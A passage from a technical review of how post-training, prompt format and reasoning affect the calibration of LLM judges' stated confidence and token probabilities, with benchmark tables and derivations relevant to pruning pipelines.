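The results suggest that preference tuning makes models more overconfident, but the effects are small. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors, the DPO version 1,641 and the SimPO version 1,687. ECE rose from 0.357 to 0.378 with DPO and to 0.390 with SimPO. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1% with DPO and to 45.4% with SimPO, which accounts for part of the increase in ECE.

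More training did more harm in a separate test of DPO, in which Huang and colleagues repeated the same preference pairs for up to ten passes. Confident errors peaked at 2,409 after the eighth pass, about 50% more than at the start, and accuracy fell to 42.9% by the tenth. The effect also depends on the model. DPO raised confident errors from 102 to 132 in an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, but it did not cause runaway growth in the gap between the top two logits in Qwen3-8B.

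These runs and the stage-by-stage comparisons are the best evidence on preference tuning itself, but they cover a narrow range of models. Nakkiran and colleagues' three-way comparison and one of Huang and colleagues' series both use models descended from Mistral-7B. The other series uses models from the Tülu 3 project, as does Xiao and colleagues' plot. All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

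### Is the chat format to blame?

Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Base models don't, so comparing a model before and after post-training also changes the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also ran the post-trained models without the template to separate the two effects. The table gives ECE on MMLU, computed from the token probabilities of all four answer options.

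| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 13 percentage points to ECE, and the template added another 3. In each family, ECE rose at least about twice as much for the smaller model as for the larger one. The comparison treats post-training as a single step, so it can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference tuning.

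The chat template matters more for extreme confidence. When Huang and colleagues ran a similar test, removing the template cut the number of confident errors by 47% in Mistral-7B, 59% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Llama 3 8B. All three models still made at least four times as many confident errors as their base versions, and Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights. Since pruning acts on the most confident verdicts, a developer should measure a judge's calibration with the exact prompt format the pipeline will use.

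### Why imitation preserves calibration and rewards don't

Pretraining and instruction tuning both use cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Suppose answer A is right in 60% of cases that look alike to the model, and B in the rest. If the model gives A probability $p$, its expected loss is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

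and this is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Honest probabilities minimise the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from single tokens to whole answers. If a base model were 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by making its favoured answers a little less likely. Long pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It usually can't do this in a long calculation, which would explain why base models lose their calibration when they reason first.

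Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should preserve calibration if the model does not overfit and the test questions resemble the training data. Three passes over a small, repetitive dataset such as Alpaca make both conditions less likely to hold. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning damaged calibration, while Nakkiran and colleagues found little damage.

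Preference tuning has a different optimum. Say 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. In the usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, the probability of preferring A is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the reward, so the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

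so the ratio between the two responses becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gave A and B equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the ratio of A's probability to B's after tuning is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. The tuned model then chooses A over B 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters do. This happens even if the reward model is accurate. With $\beta = 1$, the model would choose A 60% of the time, matching the raters. DPO has the same optimal solution.

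Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a model's preference ratio exceeds the human one. They argue that the collapse spreads from pairs of responses to multiple-choice options, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The overconfidence they measured fits this account but doesn't prove it, because they didn't trace the overconfidence on letters back to the preference pairs.

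Finite data can make the collapse worse. A preference dataset typically records one winner for each pair, with no sign that 40% of raters would have chosen the other. Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between winner and loser. As Huang and colleagues point out, the slope of the DPO loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

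which is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Their proof that the gap grows without limit is about endless training, though. By the time $\beta\Delta$ reaches 4, the push is less than a twenty-fifth of its initial strength. One pass over the data stops well short of the limit, which fits the small effects in their one-pass experiment.

### Raters and reward models that favour confidence

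Preference collapse concerns token probabilities, but stated confidence can also go wrong, because of bias in the people who label the data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters in preference datasets used for post-training were biased against text expressing uncertainty. A reward model trained on such labels learns to give hedged responses lower scores, so a wrong answer can score higher when it is stated firmly than when it comes with a warning. Reinforcement learning then steers the language model away from hedging.

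Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in the reward models themselves in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and attached confidence scores to the responses. Their test had four conditions:

- the original pair, without confidence scores
- the better response with a low score against the worse response with a high one
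- the better response with a high score against the same response with a low one
- the worse response with a high score against the same response with a low one

In the last condition, a sound reward model should prefer the worse response when it comes with low confidence, since that at least warns the reader. The reward models tended to prefer high confidence regardless of response quality. Training a language model with these reward models would teach it to write "9 out of 10" after any answer, even if its token probabilities stayed well calibrated.

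### Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness

The last stage in the Tülu 3 series rewards answers that pass an automatic check, so a taste for confident wording can't explain the rise in confident errors at that stage. The reward itself can. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the model answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

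$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A model that gave A 60% of the time, matching the true odds, would earn 0.52. A model that always gave A would earn 0.60. The best policy under this reward therefore repeats one answer on every run, and agreement confidence reads 100% on questions where accuracy is 60%. Huang and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing in the Tülu 3 models, where the entropy of the first answer token fell at every stage, from 3.6 in the base model to 1.9 after the final one.

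A correctness reward also ignores any confidence the model states, so it does nothing to make a stated 95% accurate. It gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that frontier models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Its test measures willingness to answer, but a model that seldom guesses may still misstate its confidence when it does answer.

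### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in post-trained models. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either in the user's message or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it. They tested all four options of each MMLU question this way.

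The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The gap averaged 16 percentage points across the six models when the researchers read the probability of the token "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The paper's headline figure of 26% comes from averages like these, but individual models vary widely. With phrases, the gap was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but under 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures.

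A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, since exactly one is correct. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn, so models were overconfident in both settings. Sycophancy would produce the opposite gap, since a model that deferred to users would trust their answers more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it.

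It is unknown whether preference tuning causes this effect, because the gap was measured only in post-trained models. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and an open-ended version of MMLU.

This finding matters for how a pipeline asks a judge for confidence. The candidates are normally in the user's message, so the judge treats them as someone else's work, but it writes the verdict itself. If a prompt asks for a verdict and then a confidence score in the same response, the score is inflated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into a user message before asking about it, which needs no retraining. They tested this on answers to questions, so a developer would have to check that it works as well for verdicts such as "A is better".

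### From answering questions to judging

Almost all of this evidence comes from question answering. The test closest to judging is one in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a given answer was correct, as a pointwise judge does. In the ordinary chat setting, the average ECE of the "true" probability was 0.29 for the six post-trained models, against 0.10 for their base versions. The change again varied widely between models, from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B but only from 0.19 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B. Stated percentages were poorly calibrated even before post-training, with an average ECE of 0.39 that rose to 0.61. These numbers are high partly because three of every four proposed answers were wrong, which raises the ECE of a model that is confident in everything.

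Overconfidence could be worse in pairwise judging than in these tests, because exam questions have one right answer, whereas people often disagree about which of two responses is better. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, a judge predicting a random rater's choice should have a confidence of 0.60, but preference collapse pushes it towards 1. This assumes that the effect carries over from the probabilities of whole responses, which DPO trains, to a judge's confidence, which comes from a single verdict token or a written number. Direct measurements, such as those by Tian and colleagues, do find overconfidence in judges, but they lack base versions for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether preference tuning is the cause.

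Overconfidence is harder to predict in judges that reason before giving a verdict. Their token probabilities are close to 1 however they were trained, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Their agreement confidence could be too high or too low, because Nakkiran and colleagues found the same kind of post-trained model underconfident on easy maths and overconfident on hard maths.

A threshold fitted on labelled examples could correct for overconfidence if that were the only problem. Post-training may also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which would be more serious. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. In another test, limited to answers with an average token probability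 of at least 0.95, agreement over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, barely better than guessing. Token probability did somewhat better, at 0.66 and 0.72.

This is because the models kept repeating their mistakes. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, about 70% of confident errors recurred as the same wrong answer. Rerunning such a judge would therefore expose few of its confident mistakes.

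These are all small models. The newest model in any of the comparisons is GPT-5.2. Developers of closed models don't usually release the base versions, so outside researchers can't run the same before-and-after tests on the strongest judges in use in December 2026.

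## How well do judges' stated confidence and token probabilities match their accuracy?

On hard comparisons, most judges' stated confidence and token probabilities are both well above their accuracy. Most of this gap disappears on easy comparisons, largely because accuracy rises while confidence hardly changes. Most direct measurements cover models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest judges measured are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

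### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

The widest comparison uses *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to be hard for judges. Its questions have known answers and cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark's 350 pairs each match a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is right.

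Tian and colleagues ran 14 judges on it and measured all three confidence signals, though they have token probabilities for only eight judges. The agreement figures come from ten runs per pair. The accuracies below are from the runs in which the judge also stated its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
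| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66% | 0.27 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 0.31 | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
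| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The calibration errors (ECE) range from 0.07 to 0.74 and are mostly lower for more accurate judges. GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of pairs with an ECE of 0.34, so if all of that error is overconfidence, its average token probability was about 98%. The same calculation gives 96% for GPT-4o, 97% for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% for DeepSeek-V3. When a judge is nearly certain of everything, its ECE is close to its error rate, so a lower ECE mostly means a more accurate judge.

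Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities in six of the eight models with both signals. These judges' stated confidence was too high, but a little less extreme than their token probabilities. Agreement between runs was less predictable, halving ECE for R1-Distill-Llama and nearly doubling it for Claude Sonnet 4, whose ten runs almost always gave the same verdict.

Tian and colleagues also report how accurate each judge was at the extremes of its confidence, which is the figure that matters most for pruning. But the scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are swapped between two of their tables, as are those for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so these figures can't support a claim about any single judge.

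### What the scoring rule does to these numbers

Four of the 14 judges scored below 45% on JudgeBench, although choosing between two answers at random would be right half the time. Scores can fall this low because the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it prefers the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong.

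Under this rule, a judge that guesses each verdict at random scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Tan and colleagues say GPT-4o's 51% with a plain prompt is no better than random guessing, but 50% is the chance of guessing one verdict correctly, and their score requires two correct verdicts. Tian and colleagues' accuracies are consistent with the same rule, and GPT-4o again scores 50% or 51%.

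Counting a judge as correct only when it is right in both orders can inflate expected calibration error (ECE), because confidence normally refers to one verdict, while accuracy then refers to two. For example, a judge that always reports a confidence of 0.70 and is right on 70% of single verdicts is perfectly calibrated on those verdicts. If its mistakes in the two orders are independent, it gets both verdicts right on only 49% of pairs, so its measured ECE is 0.21.

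How much of the reported error could this account for? If a judge scores $a$ on pairs and never calls a tie, its accuracy on single verdicts is at least $a$. It is at most

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

which happens when every lost pair is a contradiction. For GPT-4o's token probabilities, this gives at most 75%, against an average confidence of about 96%. So even on the most generous reading, GPT-4o was overconfident by 20 points. The same calculation leaves between 16 and 30 points for six of the other models. For DeepSeek-R1 it leaves nothing: its confidence averaged at most 85%, and its accuracy on single verdicts could have been as high as 89%.

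Most of these judges are therefore overconfident, but probably by less than the largest figures suggest. A pipeline that asks for one verdict in one order has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than the table suggests. The gap is different again for a pipeline that judges both orders and discards an option only when the verdicts agree, because it discards nothing when they contradict each other.

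### Easy benchmarks hide overconfidence

Radharapu and colleagues measured stated confidence in eight judges on two benchmarks, a larger version of JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench, which consists mostly of chat, safety and coding comparisons. None of the accuracies they report is below 50%, so they probably counted each verdict separately. The J1 models are Llama and Qwen models trained further as judges.

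| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench ECE | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 74% | 0.038 | 55% | 0.188 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 84% | 0.007 | 55% | 0.263 |
| Llama 70B | 89% | 0.045 | 64% | 0.145 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 94% | 0.078 | 67% | 0.155 |
| Qwen 32B | 94% | 0.027 | 80% | 0.107 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.043 | 78% | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 0.019 | 80% | 0.127 |
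| Llama 4 Scout | 62% | 0.067 | 58% | 0.131 |

J1-Llama-8B is the clearest example of a judge whose calibration depends on the benchmark. Its stated confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench, with an ECE of 0.007, but its ECE on JudgeBench is the highest in the table. On RewardBench, its average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, at about 84%. On JudgeBench, its accuracy was 29 points lower, while its average confidence fell only about three points, to about 81%, if the whole error is overconfidence. The ECE was low on RewardBench because the judge's accuracy there happened to match its usual confidence, not because its confidence was better at separating correct judgments from incorrect ones.

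Within one collection of tasks, calibration also tended to be worse where accuracy was lower. GPT-OSS-20B had an ECE of 0.012 when comparing answers to maths problems, where it was right 95% of the time, and 0.36 when comparing short programs, where it was right 53% of the time. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, with an ECE of 0.016 on the programs, where it was right half the time, and 0.25 on the maths.

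Measuring confidence by how often ten runs of the judge agreed did not reliably improve calibration. On JudgeBench, this agreement measure had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence for four of the eight judges and a higher one for the other four. Llama judges tended to be overconfident by this measure and Qwen judges underconfident. J1-Qwen-32B's ECE on RewardBench rose from 0.043 with stated confidence to 0.249 with agreement, because its runs disagreed far more often than its 94% accuracy warranted.

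Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in 11 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and when rating answers that might be false, a task close to a pointwise judge's. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

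Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test that varies only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. As the margin widened, the models moved towards underconfidence.

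The simplest explanation needs no vanity on the model's part. If confidence responds to difficulty but not strongly enough, the effect follows by arithmetic. Suppose a judge's average confidence on a set of pairs is

$$\mathrm{conf} = 0.8 + 0.3\,(\mathrm{acc} - 0.8)$$

Michael and colleagues measured how strongly each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence keeps pace with difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it ignores difficulty. For example, a model with a slope of 0.7 that is calibrated at 80% accuracy has 84.5% confidence at 95% accuracy, which is too low, and 72.5% confidence at 55% accuracy, which is far too high. The slope averaged 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so on questions with a one-year margin it was about as confident as it should have been only on much easier questions.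 The models' guesses were almost equally good, so the difference in slope came from their confidence.

But reasoning models show the effect too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a separate test of 12 models, found a wider gap between stated confidence and accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones for every model, including reasoning versions of Qwen. The Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident on standard tasks to almost 20 points overconfident on hard ones.

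The hard-easy effect is worse for pruning than a constant bias, which a developer could subtract. A threshold chosen on a mixture of easy and hard comparisons will be too lenient on the hard ones, and the judge matters most in a search when the candidates are hard to tell apart. J1-Llama-8B shows how large the error could be, since a team that checked it on RewardBench would have found nothing to correct.

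### Which signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones?

Two signals with the same ECE can still differ in AUROC, and so in how well a threshold picks out the mistakes.

The classic example is from 2024 and used judges that are now long out of date. Jung and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo's verdicts with the majority of human raters on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. Token probabilities and stated confidence had nearly the same ECE (0.217 and 0.215), but token probabilities had a higher AUROC, at 0.642 against 0.550. On a set of summaries, the AUROC gap was wider, at 0.731 against 0.548. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was therefore almost no use for deciding which verdicts to trust. Mistral-7B did worse, with AUROCs slightly below 0.5 for both signals on AlpacaEval.

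Results like these made token probabilities the standard recommendation. But a year later, Radharapu and colleagues tested seven judges on JudgeBench, all of which wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and stated confidence matched or beat token probabilities for every judge. The AUROC ran from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence and from 0.44 to 0.64 for token probabilities, so even the best result was a weak signal.

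A model's stated confidence and token probabilities are also less closely related than one might expect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them across eight tasks. The association between stated confidence and the logits tended to rise with model size in base models, but levelled off or fell in instruction-tuned models. A larger judge's stated confidence therefore may not reflect its token probabilities.

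### Why token probabilities bunch up near 1

When a judge reasons first, the token probability answers a narrower question than the designer has in mind. Let $x$ be the prompt and $r$ a piece of written reasoning. The probability that the judge ends up choosing A is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(A \mid x, r)$$

In a single run, the pipeline generates one line of reasoning $r$ and reads $p(A \mid x, r)$. Suppose half of the possible lines of reasoning end in "so A is better" and half in "so B is better". Whichever one the judge writes, the verdict token that follows repeats its conclusion with a probability of perhaps 0.999. The judge is evenly split between A and B, but a single run can't show this. Agreement confidence instead estimates the average on the left-hand side.

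Structured output has much the same effect. Production systems usually ask the judge for JSON, a machine-readable format with named fields, and the verdict often has to agree with an analysis that the judge writes in the same response. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) measured this effect with GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks that test whether a source supports a claim. Between 99.4% and 100% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. If those probabilities were calibrated, fewer than one in a thousand of those verdicts would be wrong. But on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, 95% of the judge's wrong verdicts had a probability above 0.999.

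On these benchmarks, the ranking carried almost no information. The AUROC was 0.52 on FEVER, 0.51 on SciFact, which has claims about biomedical research, and 0.37 on SummEval, which tests whether a news summary is consistent with its article. Saturation alone would not rule out a useful ranking, since 0.99999 is higher than 0.9995.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to have higher probabilities than correct ones. Qi and colleagues found this repeatedly in three open models, the 4, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.42 on SummEval and from 0.42 to 0.49 on FEVER. The largest model had the lowest value, 0.33 on SummEval. Pruning based on that model's most confident verdicts would work worse than pruning based on verdicts picked at random.

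Reversing the scores is a tempting fix, but it would fail on the next task. Qi and colleagues work at the job site Indeed, and they also tested GPT-4.1-mini on seven of the company's own checks of generated text, with about 476 labelled examples for each. Here the token probabilities did well:

- 0.84 for whether a listed skill is relevant
- 0.72 for whether claims about a candidate match the résumé, and 0.71 for whether details match the job posting
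- 0.91 for logical plausibility and 0.995 for grammar
- 0.91 for whether the text makes any claims about the candidate at all
- 0.60 for whether it promises too much

Some of the high values are based on very few errors. The judge was right 98.7% of the time on whether the text makes claims about the candidate, which leaves about six errors to rank. The middle values are more reliable because each is based on roughly 50 errors or more. Stated confidence was available for four of the checks. It did worse than token probabilities on three of them and better on overpromising, where it scored 0.74.

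The same model's token probabilities, for the same kind of output, were worthless on public benchmarks but useful on several tasks at one company. Nobody has a rule that predicts when they will be useful, so a developer has to measure AUROC on the pipeline's own task, with enough labelled examples to include a few dozen errors.

Wang and colleagues' measurements on GPT-4o suggest that token probabilities stay more informative if the judge gives its verdict before any reasoning. But skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that o3-mini's accuracy rose from 71% to 77% to 81% as they allowed it more reasoning, while GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, reached 57% with their best prompt. Few designers would give up that much accuracy for a more informative confidence score. Later methods estimate confidence from other sources, such as the reasoning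 itself or the model's hidden states.

### Using the whole score distribution

Token probabilities have a second use, which is to sharpen the score itself. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 gives many of them a 4. G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the written score with the average over all the scores the judge might have written:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \; p(s)$$

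Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, can separate answers that receive the same written score. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 0.6, 3 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the weighted average is 3.8. If another answer also gets a written 4 but the probabilities of 3 and 5 are swapped, its average is 4.2. Wang and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 and found that using the distribution worked better than taking the judge's single most likely output, whether the judge scored answers one at a time, compared two or ranked a list.

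After written reasoning the method adds little, because the average is then almost exactly the score the judge wrote.

### Has stated confidence overtaken token probabilities?

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that the preference for token probabilities is out of date because, on recent GPT models, a well-designed prompt makes stated confidence the better signal. Hsiao makes two additions to a plain prompt that asks for a True or False verdict on one output and a confidence from 0 to 100. The plain prompt also describes each confidence range. For example, 95 to 100 is for trivially obvious cases, and below 25 the judge should consider changing its answer.

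The first is a warning in the prompt that reads, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations." The prompt also says that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers False, and asks it to look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high score. The second has the judge debate itself in a single response. It argues for True, then for False, quoting the source each time, and then decides.

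Hsiao tested ten models on 2,700 examples from nine tasks in the AggreFact collection, in which a model judges whether a source supports a statement. The expected calibration error (ECE) here uses bins of equal size.

| Judge | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, full recipe | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.080 | 0.041 | −1.1 |
| o1 | 0.110 | 0.058 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.112 | 0.044 | −2.4 |
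| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.084 | 0.059 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.177 | 0.135 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.097 | 0.076 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.127 | 0.091 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.091 | 0.033 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.102 | 0.081 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 0.112 | −0.3 |

The recipe lowered the ECE of every model. The five older models lost some accuracy, but the five newer ones mostly did not. (Hsiao calls the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out in 2025.) Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning, one short passage of text. The debate widened the range of scores in many of the models but barely changed calibration, and it made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 slightly worse calibrated than the warning alone.

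The newer models are not clearly better calibrated than the older ones. With the plain prompt, the average ECE is 0.113 for the older group and 0.110 for the newer one. With the full recipe, the averages are 0.067 and 0.079. GPT-5.4 is worse calibrated than GPT-4o under both prompts. The newer models are, however, better at following a demanding prompt without losing accuracy.

The claim about token probabilities rests on a separate test with SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 17 summaries each, which experts rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. Hsiao compared how well the summaries were ranked by stated confidence and by a G-Eval average from token probabilities. The match between stated confidence and the experts' ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o through GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's went up and down. On the more subjective qualities, where the experts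 agreed less with each other, stated confidence held up better in the two GPT-5 models, but G-Eval did in the two older ones.

This is decent evidence that Hsiao's prompt ranks summaries well, but weaker evidence about using confidence for pruning. The comparison covers four models from one company, because no other leading developer returned token probabilities over several releases. It measures agreement with human ratings, so it does not show which signal better predicts the judge's own mistakes. GPT-5.4 also returns token probabilities only with its reasoning switched off, which may put G-Eval at a disadvantage.

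The study also covers only judges that score a single output, and leaves out maths, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. Most published search systems that prune candidates work on those tasks, and many compare candidates in pairs, so it is unclear whether the warning would help them. The hard-easy effect gives some reason for caution, since a judge that is already underconfident on easy comparisons would become more so if the prompt told it to doubt itself.

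### Round numbers leave few thresholds to choose from

A practical drawback of stated confidence is that the judge uses only a few numbers, which ECE and AUROC don't make obvious. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used eight values in the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. On three other datasets it never used more than 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved the same way, with or without reasoning. Michael and colleagues found that some reasoning models are less prone to this. On the life-expectancy questions, 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidences were round numbers, compared with 100% of GPT-4o's.

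Eight confidence values allow only eight possible thresholds. On the film reviews, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of verdicts left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant moving to the next threshold up and setting aside 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover the missing detail by looking at the probabilities of the digits. When the model writes "95", it also gave some probability to other digits in each position. Their method takes the expected value:

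$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \; P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \; P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0 as the units digit. The confidence becomes 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. Another verdict with a written "95" but higher probabilities for those digits might come out at 94.8, so the pipeline can now distinguish the two. The formula treats the digits as independent, although the units probabilities depend on the tens digit the model wrote. This matters little because the tens digit dominates the result.

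On the four datasets, the method produced between 630 and 2,227 different values. On the film reviews, 98% accuracy now required setting aside only 28.1% of verdicts. But the quality of the signal hardly changed, with average AUROC going from 0.661 to 0.670 and average ECE from 0.235 to 0.234. Weighting the digits therefore gives a designer finer control over the threshold but does little to reduce overconfidence. These were classification tasks, so the gain is untested for judges that compare answers.

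Agreement confidence is even coarser, because with ten runs and two possible verdicts, the majority's share can only be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. If a pipeline should discard an option only when there is less than a 1% chance that it is needed, the strictest available rule is to require all ten runs to agree, and even that doesn't guarantee 99% accuracy.

This coarseness has also misled researchers. They often compare confidence signals by plotting accuracy against the share of verdicts set aside and measuring the area under the curve. Many published comparisons join the points with straight lines, which gives a method credit for thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five methods with Qwen3-32B, and agreement over four samples ranked first when scored this way. It ranked last when they drew the curve in steps, which counts only the thresholds a user could set.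 Some older evidence for repeated sampling may therefore need checking.

### Which models still provide token probabilities?

Weighting digits, G-Eval and plain token-probability confidence all need an API that returns the probabilities, and commercial developers have been withdrawing them. Hsiao's survey of the main closed models runs to March 2026:

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, for the 20 likeliest tokens |
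| o1, GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, for the 5 likeliest tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, for the 20 likeliest tokens |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| All Claude models | No |

Qi and colleagues specify a reasoning effort of "none" for GPT-5.4. The temperature setting, which designers use to vary repeated runs, is restricted to the same configuration, so a team that wants this model to reason also loses some control over confidence measured by agreement between runs. Open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 have no such limits, because anyone who runs them can read every logit.

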